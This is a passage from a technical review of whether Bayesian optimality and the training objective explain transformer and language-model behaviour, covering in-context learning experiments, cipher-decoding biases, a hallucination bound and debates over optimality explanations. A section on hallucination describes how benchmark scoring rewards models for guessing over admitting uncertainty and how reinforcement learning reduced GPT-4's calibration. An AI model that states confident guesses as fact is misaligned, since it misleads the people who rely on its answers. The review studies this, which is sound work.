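This suggests a different reading of the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. If the loss gap is tiny, the switch may come so late that nobody trains long enough to see it. In the urn experiments, even networks with many tasks drifted slowly towards memorizing, and Wurgaft and colleagues say this refutes the claim that such networks only get closer to the generalizing predictor.

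The earlier result is harder to dismiss. In the small regression networks, the step at which a network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47 up to about 1,000 tasks. With more tasks, the networks were still getting closer at 2 million steps, much later than the trend implied. The formula can't be checked against this result because its weight on the memorizing predictor rises from the first step, so it has no later point of closest approach. It could predict the eventual switch correctly without accounting for whatever caused the break in the trend.

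### Where the formula may not apply

At N = 0, the formula gives the generalizing predictor almost all the weight whenever the complexity gap is large, as if an untrained network could already solve new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well, with a cut-off set by a rule of thumb. The formula doesn't cover the earlier period, when the network first learns to behave like either predictor.

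It also requires the right candidate predictors. Two are enough for these settings, but Park and colleagues needed four for networks trained on a mixture of Markov chains, which are sequences where the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the formula to be straightforward to extend, but they have not done so. Nobody has a list of candidates for ordinary text.

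The formula was fitted on sequences from training tasks and remains untested on new tasks, where the choice between the two predictors matters most to a user. It also requires the network's outputs, though not its weights, because α, β and γ are fitted to the network's own forecasts. Most of the held-out points probably had fitted neighbours on the grid, so the check is little evidence of how well the formula would predict a network of a new size or on a new kind of task. Because β varies regularly with width, someone might be able to predict a new network from related networks. Until someone tries this, a sceptic can ask how much a simplicity prior explains if its strength is set after the fact.

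### Different beliefs behind the same forecast

Another weakness of these comparisons is that they infer a network's prior from its forecasts, and different priors can produce the same forecast. A predictor trained on coins of every bias and one trained only on coins with biases 0.1 and 0.9 both give the first flip a 50% chance of being a 1.

Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression with two coefficients, where the only data point so far is x = (1, 1), y = 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that makes some coefficients likely to be zero, the likely answers are near (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is again (0.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, −1), both posteriors give a mean forecast of 0, but values near 0 are likely under the first, while values near 1 or −1 are likely under the second. The squared-error comparisons in the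 earlier regression studies use only the mean, so they cannot distinguish these posteriors.

Their remedy is predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics. For a coin network, it works like this:

1. Give the network a prompt of flips, or no prompt at all.
2. Draw the next flip at random using the network's own probabilities, add it to the sequence, and repeat many times.
3. Record the proportion of ones in the finished sequence.
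4. Start again from the same prompt, many times over, and plot the proportions.

The plot approximates the network's prior over biases when there is no prompt, and its posterior when there is one. For the two coin predictors above, the first predictor's plot would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second's would have peaks near 0.1 and 0.9. The method relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the flips never affects their probability, however long the sequence, the flips behave as though they came from a coin with a fixed, unknown bias, and the proportion of ones approaches that bias.

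The method uses only the network's forecasts, but far more of them than a comparison at a single prompt does. In the coin example, the two predictors already differ after one flip. If that flip is a one, the first predictor gives a probability of about 0.67 to another one, and the second gives 0.82. Generating long continuations collects many such differences.

On a coin network trained with a uniform prior, the recovered prior and posterior were both close to the correct ones. For regression, Aswadi and colleagues trained networks to give probabilities for different values of y, then generated further examples and fitted w to them. With eight training tasks, the recovered prior clustered around those eight, and after a prompt from one of them the posterior matched the memorizing predictor's. The main earlier findings also held. As the number of training tasks increased, the networks' posteriors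 shifted from the memorizing one to the generalizing one, and with 32 tasks a regression network first approached the generalizing posterior and then moved to the memorizing one. With the urns, the shift with more tasks was visible in the posteriors but not in a direct comparison of forecasts at the same prompt length.

When the researchers gave the eight-task regression network a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing predictor's nor the generalizing predictor's. The network may really do something else on unfamiliar input, or its forecasts may depend on the order of the examples in a way that breaks the method's assumptions. The researchers could not tell which explanation is right, because nobody has a practical way to check those assumptions for a trained transformer.

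### Predictions with no fitted constants

In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke published a comparison that requires neither a choice between two predictors nor fitted constants. They drew a new source for every training sequence, so there was no fixed set of tasks to memorize. The training objective therefore had a single optimum, the Bayesian predictor based on the family of sources and the prior. They could calculate this predictor's performance without looking at the network.

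The coin networks were the simplest case. A Bayesian predictor saves about 2.29 bits when its prior allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the transformer trained on those two biases saved 2.293 bits. The harder sources had structure that the network could exploit. In one, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own Markov chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8-by-8 probability tables instead of one 64-by-64 table. Two-layer transformers came close to the optimum on this source, and four-layer ones came closer.

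Feder and Urbanke then changed the test conditions without retraining the transformer, and calculated what the optimal predictor would do. In one test, they shuffled the meanings of the 64 symbols. The optimal predictor would keep splitting each symbol into the old pairs, so it would never use some of the information in the sequence. They calculated that this would add 2.237 bits of loss per symbol in the long run. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss was 2.309 bits for the transformer and 2.299 bits for the optimal predictor. A longer prompt would not eliminate the extra loss for either one.

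In another test, they replaced the probability tables of one or both chains partway through a sequence. The optimal predictor's extra loss should be twice as large when both change as when only one does. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350 bits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any predictor that treats the two halves separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

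The researchers also asked when a network should copy, that is, expect a symbol to be followed by whatever followed it before. They trained one transformer on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled ones, which preserved how common each symbol was but removed any information in the order. The difference between their losses measures how much the order helps prediction. For one source, after 64 symbols, using the order lowered the transformer's loss by 0.263 bits and the optimal predictor's by 0.262. When the source made each symbol independent of the one before, trying to use the order slightly raised the loss for both.

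On sequences like those in training, a small gap between the network's loss and the optimal loss means that the network's forecasts are close to optimal on average, because the gap equals the average divergence between the two sets of forecasts. This no longer holds if the test sequences come from a different source, where two predictors could have equal losses but different forecasts. Feder and Urbanke also caution that matching the optimal loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior.

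The small networks failed when the structure was hidden. In a version with 16 symbols, the assignment of symbols to pairs changed from one sequence to the next, so a predictor had to infer it each time. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs. The extra loss was 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs and 0.038 for the optimal one. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040. The optimum was the same for all of these networks, and an analyst could not have predicted from the objective that two layers would fall short of it. The larger networks also had more training sequences and a different training schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra layers helped.

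## How well does it predict large language models?

Nobody can compute the optimal forecast for web text, so we can't directly measure how far a large language model falls short of it. Researchers have instead used the training objective to predict which questions a model will get wrong, then tested it on those questions. The leading attempt is *Embers of autoregression*, by McCoy and colleagues ("autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it).

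### Why common answers should win

One of their tasks is to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the decoded sentence is common or unusual.

McCoy and colleagues argue that it will matter to a text predictor. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

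P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the coded message fits a proposed decoding. The second is the probability of that decoding as text. If the model's likelihoods were exact, every wrong decoding would have a likelihood of zero, and the second factor would make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely exact, so wrong decodings get a small likelihood, and a wrong decoding that is a common sentence can score higher than the correct one if that is rare.

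GPT-4 made such an error on a sentence that ended "their names were chanted for security reasons", answering "changed" instead of "chanted". The rot-13 forms of these words, "punatrq" and "punagrq", differ by one letter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the sentence with "changed" is 1,000 times as probable as the one with "chanted", and that the model gives the coded message a likelihood of 0.9 under "chanted" and 0.01 under "changed". The odds are then 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.9 × 1, or about 11 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The right answer would be more probable only if the likelihood under "changed" were below 0.0009.

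The prediction therefore depends on the model falling short of the optimum. A perfect predictor would decode rare sentences as reliably as common ones, except where the training text contained decoding mistakes. The objective suggests the direction of the errors but doesn't determine their number, which depends on how noisy the likelihoods are.

McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this argument:

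- Models will be more accurate when the right output is a probable piece of text.
- They will be more accurate on tasks that are common in the training text, because a rare task gives them few examples from which to learn the likelihoods.
- They will sometimes be more accurate on probable inputs, but mainly when the answer depends on knowledge of that particular input, such as a named person's birthday.

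### Eleven tasks and five models

They gave 11 tasks to five models (Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5), using prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. The tasks included ciphers, sorting, counting, multiplication, forming acronyms and reversing lists of words. For the sentence tasks, they took ordinary sentences from a news site, used another language model to substitute less likely words, then shuffled the words to make the least likely versions.

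GPT-4's scores show all three effects. The counting figures are from Ku and colleagues, who summarise the same research.

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Common sentence: 51% | Improbable word sequence: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a common sentence: 97% | Answer is improbable: 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | Answer is a common sentence: 83% | Answer is improbable: 2% |
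| Count the letters in a list | Answer is 30: 97% | Answer is 29: 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Common sentence: 21% | Improbable word sequence: 11% |

The output's probability had a statistically significant effect on every model's performance in all five tasks that varied it, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, and Claude 3 formed likely and unlikely acronyms about equally well.

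Task frequency sometimes had a very large effect. In a large sample of web text, the most common shift ciphers move each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with these shifts and fewer than 3% with any other, although the procedure is the same. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method of decoding. Models were also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were much better at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use.

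Input probability made little difference on most tasks. On the birthday task, it had a large effect on all five models.

Almost any theory of learning would predict that practice helps. The contrast between inputs and outputs is better evidence, because McCoy and colleagues predicted it from the details of the Bayesian argument. The wrong answers are also better evidence. Given a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities, GPT-4 produced "To be or not to be". If a model cannot decode a cipher, its likelihoods are about equal for every sentence, so P(output) decides the answer and one would expect a famous quotation.

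McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't specific to next-word prediction. They would expect any system that models the distribution of text to favour probable outputs, and any system that learns from statistics to do better on common tasks.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, looked for priors over the shifts themselves. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked what shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for one shift over another, so any consistent preference must come from the model. All three models had clear preferences, which differed from model to model. Knowing only that these models were trained to predict text, someone could have expected them to have some preferences, but not these particular ones.

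### Models trained to reason

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. o1 did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare tasks. For example, it scored 99.9% at the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, and 100% at the common version, which uses the first letter.

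But o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It scored about equally well on the common and rare tasks in the original pairs, perhaps because it made too few errors for a difference to show. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded sentences were improbable, it was better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for rot-12 than for rot-13, and for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even where its accuracy was nearly identical. On the other three pairs of tasks, the amount of reasoning hardly differed.

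McCoy and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the reasoning training and the remaining bias to text prediction. This explanation is plausible, but if the bias had disappeared, they could have attributed that to the reasoning training too, so the follow-up is a weaker test of their approach than the original experiments.

There appears to be no direct repeat of these tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Several related experiments give a mixed picture:

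- *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating better instructions, which helped most on uncommon cipher shifts. It also improved the results of some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting.
- In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but repeatedly doubted its answer because it "does not make sense in English". It then failed to encode a message.
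- *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On the hardest questions about very complex sentences, Claude without reasoning scored 18.0% when the sentence was plausible and 15.6% when it was implausible. With reasoning, it scored 58.8% and 60.8%, so the small advantage for plausible sentences was gone. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more from reasoning on the plausible sentences.
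- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 well-known logic puzzles so that their usual solutions no longer applied. Eleven leading models often gave the old solutions anyway. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found similar errors when it made famous puzzles trivially easy.

The puzzle results resemble the "changed" error: the models gave a familiar answer instead of the one that fit the question. But neither puzzle study measured how probable the answers were as text, so the results support the Bayesian account only weakly. Newer models have replaced the ones used in all these experiments.

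### Why a good text predictor states falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used the training objective to explain a more familiar kind of error. They assumed that the training text contains no false statements. A model that predicted this text perfectly would also make no false statements, but it would need an impossible amount of data. A model could also avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would predict the text poorly. They therefore asked how often a model must err if it predicts well from limited data.

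Kalai and colleagues answered it by comparing two jobs, producing valid statements and recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Let p be the true distribution of text and q the model's. The recognition test uses an equal mix of statements drawn from p and false ones chosen at random from E. The model accepts a statement x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|. If A is the set of accepted statements, then

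2 × (misclassification rate) = p(rejected) + (number of false statements accepted)/|E|.

Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the last term is no greater than the probability that the model produces one of them. The term p(rejected) differs from q(rejected) by at most δ = |q(A) − p(A)|. And q(rejected) consists of the rejected false statements plus the rejected valid ones, which together have a probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding these up gives the bound:

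rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

For each person, there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is small. If nothing in the training text helps tell a true birthday from a false one, the misclassification rate is close to one half. The bound is then close to 1 − δ, so if δ is small, almost every such birthday the model states will be wrong.

The training objective enters the argument through δ. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every accepted statement by the same number, slightly above or below 1, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the log loss under this change is q(A) − p(A). If the slope isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and training should find it. The argument therefore assumes only that training has removed this one simple flaw, which is much weaker than assuming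 the model is optimal.

A small δ is a basic form of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. A model that never states falsehoods when it cannot tell true from false must have a large δ, so it predicts the text worse than it could.

Kalai and colleagues also derived a bound that uses only counts from the training data. It applies to facts with no pattern behind them. Let r be the proportion of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and N the number of examples. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

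rate of false statements ≥ r − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model trained to predict text should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives a lower bound of 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for one million.

Facts that appear exactly once matter because, by an estimate Alan Turing devised, their share of a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. So if many birthdays appear only once, many others don't appear at all, and a model can only guess those.

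By the same argument, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for text prediction to cause false statements about systematic facts, such as arithmetic, or about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of books and articles. The bound therefore does not explain invented references, which have been one of the most notorious errors of language models.

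Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to models that are poorly suited to the task. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words to predict the next one cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of…" (her mind) and "He lost it and was completely out of…" (his mind). Both end in "out of", so the model must fail at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues explain letter-counting errors similarly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, counts correctly. These explanations depend on the model's design as well as its objective.

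### Rewards for guessing and the loss of calibration

Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

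They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the model loses nine points for each mistake, so a guess that is 80% likely to be right isn't worth making.

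This part of the argument is weaker than the bound because benchmarks are not the training objective. They influence training only to the extent that developers choose rewards, data and models to raise the scores. The argument shows that guessing is optimal for a test-taker, but whether a given model was ever rewarded for guessing depends on details that companies seldom publish.

Post-training can also change a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce two OpenAI plots that compare GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. The plots cover only one model from 2023 and one kind of question, but the change is what one would expect from the two objectives.

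Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that on a certain kind of question a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and that each answer is right that often. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. The optimum for reward training with a drift penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(average reward/β). With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise from 7:3 to about 127:1. The model now gives A a probability of over 99%, though A is still right only 70% of the time. This is the optimum of the later objective, although an analyst who considered only text prediction would count it as a departure from the optimum.

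### Testing a model on data it makes up

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models for the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Given the data so far, the forecast for the next item must equal the average forecast for any later item, where the model itself generates the items in between. The generated items contain no new information, so they should not change the model's forecasts on average.

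The coin predictor with a uniform prior has this property. After 5 ones in 32 flips, its forecast for a one is 6/34. Suppose it generates another flip from its own forecast. If the flip is a one, which has a probability of 6/34, the next forecast is 7/35. If it is a zero, which has a probability of 28/34, the next forecast is 6/35. The average is

(6/34) × (7/35) + (28/34) × (6/35) = 6/34,

the same as before.

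Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had them generate many continuations. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers checked whether the proportion of ones drifted along a continuation and whether the flips were correlated as they should be, and compared the results with the range that a Bayesian predictor would produce. In continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. In continuations of 100 flips, more models fell outside it.

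Small errors build up over a long run. If each generated flip had, for illustration, a 1% chance of sending the model off course, 22% of runs of 25 flips and 63% of runs of 100 would go off course. Errors also become part of the input for later forecasts. Falck and colleagues expected any approximate predictor to fail on long enough runs, so they focused on short ones.

Failures on short runs are therefore more serious, and they occurred in the other experiments. When the data were numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of it. When the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. In the coin experiment, a model's uncertainty about the bias should shrink at a known rate as it is given more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while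 Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to that rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, because their experiments show that the models fail to treat the data as independent draws from one unknown source. But an optimal predictor of web text might also fail this test while being perfectly Bayesian about the text it was trained on. It would have to allow for the possibility that a string of zeros and ones came from a computer file, or from a person trying to write something that looks random, and in those cases the order matters. The models' failures do cast doubt on using predictive Monte Carlo to recover a large model's prior, since that method also assumes that order makes no difference.

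The same problem affects a comparison with simpler predictors. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested language models on continuing strings from simple made-up languages. Methods that only count which symbol usually follows the last few symbols tended to do better than the language models, including GPT-5. An ideal predictor given the procedure used to generate the languages would do at least as well as these methods on average. But such strings are presumably rare in training text, so a model can do badly on them with almost no effect on its loss, and separately trained models may do badly in different ways.

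### Incoherent probabilities

Language models also break the rules of probability when they state probabilities in words. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should sum to 1. For two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 for probabilities of logically related events, and its answers systematically broke these rules. When GPT-4 was asked about the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events it rated as neither very likely nor very unlikely.

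People make similar errors, and the log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write. If people's stated probabilities don't add up, an optimal text predictor should sometimes write probabilities that don't add up either, although the network's final step would still make its next-token probabilities sum to 1. Incoherent answers therefore show that a model isn't a rational judge of chances, but they aren't evidence that it falls short at predicting text.

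But imitation cannot be the whole explanation. Ku and colleagues report that models choosing between gambles were almost perfectly rational when they reasoned step by step and much more erratic when they didn't. When asked to predict what people would choose, the models predicted far more rational choices than people actually make. A model that had only learned to imitate people should not make that mistake. Perhaps people write about gambles more sensibly than they bet, but we can't tell from the training objective alone.

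### Predicting both successes and errors

An account based on the training objective could fit any result if researchers attributed right answers to the objective and wrong ones to noise. McCoy and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues reduce this risk by relating errors to quantities they can count in the training text, such as how often a cipher appears or how many facts appear only once. If GPT-4 had made as many errors on common ciphers as on rare ones, that would have been evidence against the account. Claude 3's success on some rare shifts is mild evidence against it, as are Claude's nearly equal scores on plausible and implausible sentences.

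The account is much less useful for predicting the size of the effects. The Bayesian argument doesn't give the figures of 51% for common sentences and 13% for improbable ones. Calculating them requires knowing how noisy the model's likelihoods are, and so far researchers have had to infer this from the errors themselves. For small transformers on known tasks, by contrast, they could calculate the expected loss before looking at the network.

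Other explanations may also fit the same error. Keller and Eisenmann describe a psychological test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the subject has to say what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 passed the standard test, but Tomer Ullman found that it often failed when the bag was transparent. The Bayesian explanation would be that the familiar answer, "chocolate", outweighed the one that fitted the story, "popcorn". Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what the change implied, in this case that the person can see the popcorn. They concluded that the models had failed to work this out from the word "transparent". But the extra sentence also makes the right answer fit the prompt better, which in Bayesian terms raises its likelihood, so both explanations predict that it will help.

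## Does an optimality account explain a network or only redescribe it?

Biologists and psychologists argued about optimality explanations long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Defenders think showing that a behaviour is optimal can explain why it occurs. Critics reply that an analyst with enough freedom can find some goal for which almost any behaviour is optimal, so calling the behaviour optimal adds nothing to the description.

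### Explanations that leave details out

Many animal species produce about as many males as females. R. A. Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. Every animal has one mother and one father, so if females outnumber males two to one, the average male has twice as many offspring as the average female. Parents who produce more sons will then have more grandchildren, and the tendency to produce sons will spread until the numbers are equal. (This assumes that sons and daughters cost the same to raise and that the population mates freely.)

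Fisher's argument leaves out how an embryo becomes male. It applies both to mammals, where the father's sperm determines the sex, and to birds, where the mother's egg does. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that such models explain because one can show that the details they omit make no difference to the result. Fisher's reasoning also predicts exceptions. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete with each other to mate with their sisters, so extra sons bring a mother few extra grandchildren, and mothers produce mostly daughters.

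The corresponding claim about neural networks would be that the architecture and the details of training make no difference to the forecasts, as long as the network is large enough and trains long enough. This is sometimes false for the networks people actually train. For example, the optimum alone cannot explain why Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformers did so badly on the source with hidden structure.

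In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) defend another kind of short explanation. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who can say how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short account of a trained network's weights exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where any short set of rules leaves a lot of room for improvement. They expect object recognition to resemble Go, because the world is full of unrelated facts. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. A network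 can get such facts only from its training data, and a description short enough to read would have to omit most of them.

This supports explaining a network by its whole training recipe, not just its objective, and it doesn't require the trained network to be optimal. Lillicrap and Kording also concede that nobody could grasp the training data as a whole. Someone who has read the 100 lines of code knows why the network became good at recognising objects, but not how it will label a particular blurred photograph.

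### The just-so-story objection

The best-known attack on optimality explanations is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on arches, which leave tapering triangular spaces between them. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, though the mosaics in them fit so well that the architect might seem to have made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of assuming that every trait was an adaptation, and of trying another story about its purpose whenever one failed. Critics call these "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots.

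Psychologists then had the same argument about Bayesian models of the mind. According to *The Bayesian boom*, Jones and Love complained in 2011 that most such models are barely constrained, because they use neither measurements of the environment nor data on mental processes. Bowers and Davis went through examples in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012).

In one illusion, objects seem to move more slowly when the contrast is low. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it by assuming that people expect slow movement and rely more on this expectation when they see poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior over speeds is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 100, and that a noisy visual measurement puts an object's speed at 10. If the noise variance is 25, the best estimate is 10 × 100/(100 + 25), or 8. In fog, with a noise variance of 100, it falls to 5.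 But Weiss and colleagues said they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers later found that people often overestimate fast speeds at low contrast, and defenders of the model answered that a different prior could fit this too. For example, moving the mean of the prior to 20 changes the two estimates to 12 and 15, so the object now seems faster in fog.

An analyst can also change the objective that a behavior is assumed to optimize. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues argued that jumping early is optimal because goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they didn't jump. This is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, an analyst could have called that optimal for preventing goals.

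Assumptions can even change from task to task. In one reasoning test, people see cards showing A, K, 2 and 7 and must say which to turn over to check that every card with an A has a 2 on the other side. They often choose the irrelevant 2 and rarely choose the 7, which matters. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that the usual choices are the most informative ones if As and 2s are rare. But their model needed the opposite assumption to fit 65 other experiments, in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from an "if" statement. They replied that the two tasks lead people to interpret the statements differently.

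### What the Bayesians replied

Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011), told Jones and Love that nobody holds the extreme view they attacked. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), replied to Bowers and Davis that not even the most fervent Bayesian believes people are optimal. Researchers compare behaviour with an optimal solution because a match may show why people behave as they do. Such a model contains a hypothesis about the problem people are solving, and experiments can refute it.

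They also addressed flexibility, distinguishing a model of one behaviour from the framework used to build models. An experiment can refute a model, but no single experiment could refute the Bayesian framework, just as none could refute the germ theory of disease. They denied that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than others. Bayesians have to state their priors, while the equivalent choices in other models attract less attention. For example, several rival models of reading use the logarithm of a word's frequency only because it fits the data.

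The best evidence for Bayesian models of cognition comes from cases where researchers had less freedom to adjust them. In 2006, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as how long a man would live, given his current age. They took the prior from real statistics, and people's answers often matched the optimal ones. Another example is a chain of people passing information along. Suppose each person samples a hypothesis from the posterior, given the data the previous person produced, then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next. If the first person's hypothesis comes from the prior, so does everyone else's, because drawing data from a hypothesis and then a hypothesis from the data leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Under mild conditions, a long chain approaches this distribution wherever it starts. The message should therefore drift towards what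 people already believed, whatever its subject, and psychologists have tested this prediction.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, doubted that optimality was a side issue, noting that Weiss and colleagues had called their paper "Motion illusions as optimal percepts". They added that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular prior, because another prior might fit as well. They said better evidence would be a novel prediction, or a better account of more data than the alternatives give. The two sides were closer on this point than their tone suggests, since Griffiths and colleagues also judged frameworks by the new predictions they produce. The dispute has not ended. *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, a later critique, opens with a complaint about theories that need ever more elaborate modifications to handle anomalies.

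### Adding the cost of thinking

Some behaviour falls short of the ideal in a regular way. Suppose exactly one of two options is rewarded each time, and the first option is rewarded 70% of the time. A person who wants the most rewards should always choose the first, but people tend to choose it only about 70% of the time. Griffiths and colleagues describe an explanation by Edward Vul and others, in which people imagine one outcome, drawn according to its probability, and act on it. This is sensible if imagining more outcomes would improve their choices too little to justify the extra time or effort.

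Falk Lieder and Griffiths developed this idea into a general method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The analyst looks among the procedures that a mind could carry out for the one that maximises

E[value of the decision] − cost of the computation.

As an invented example, suppose a person chooses between two options that win 70% and 30% of the time. Each draw favors the better option 70% of the time, and the person follows the majority of the draws. A win is worth 1, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the person's total. With one draw, the person wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of the time, for a net payoff of 0.56. Three draws raise the win rate to 61.4% but lower the net payoff to 0.554, and further draws lower it more. One draw is therefore best, so it is optimal to choose the better option 70% of the time. If each draw subtracts 0.01 instead, five draws are best, and the person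 should choose the better option 84% of the time.

Like the goalkeeper's feelings, the cost of a draw can be chosen to fit behaviour already observed. An analyst who has seen people choose the better option 84% of the time can set the cost to 0.01. But the method also makes a testable prediction. Only the ratio of cost to payoff matters, so if a draw costs 0.02, doubling the payoff should raise the proportion of better choices from 70% to 84%.

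The rational analysis by Wurgaft and colleagues applies a similar idea to transformers.

### What changes for artificial networks

An analyst who could choose a network's objective freely could call any behaviour optimal. The formula for reward training shows how. With a drift penalty of weight β, the optimal model gives each answer y a probability proportional to π(y) exp(r(y)/β), where π is the reference model and r the reward. Take any model q that gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, and define

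r(y) = β log(q(y)/π(y)).

Then π(y) exp(r(y)/β) = q(y), so q is the optimum for this reward. For example, suppose there are two answers, β is 0.5, and training raised the probability of the second answer from 10% to 40%. The new probabilities are optimal if the second answer's reward is about 0.90 higher than the first's. Likewise, any text predictor is optimal for text that follows its own probabilities.

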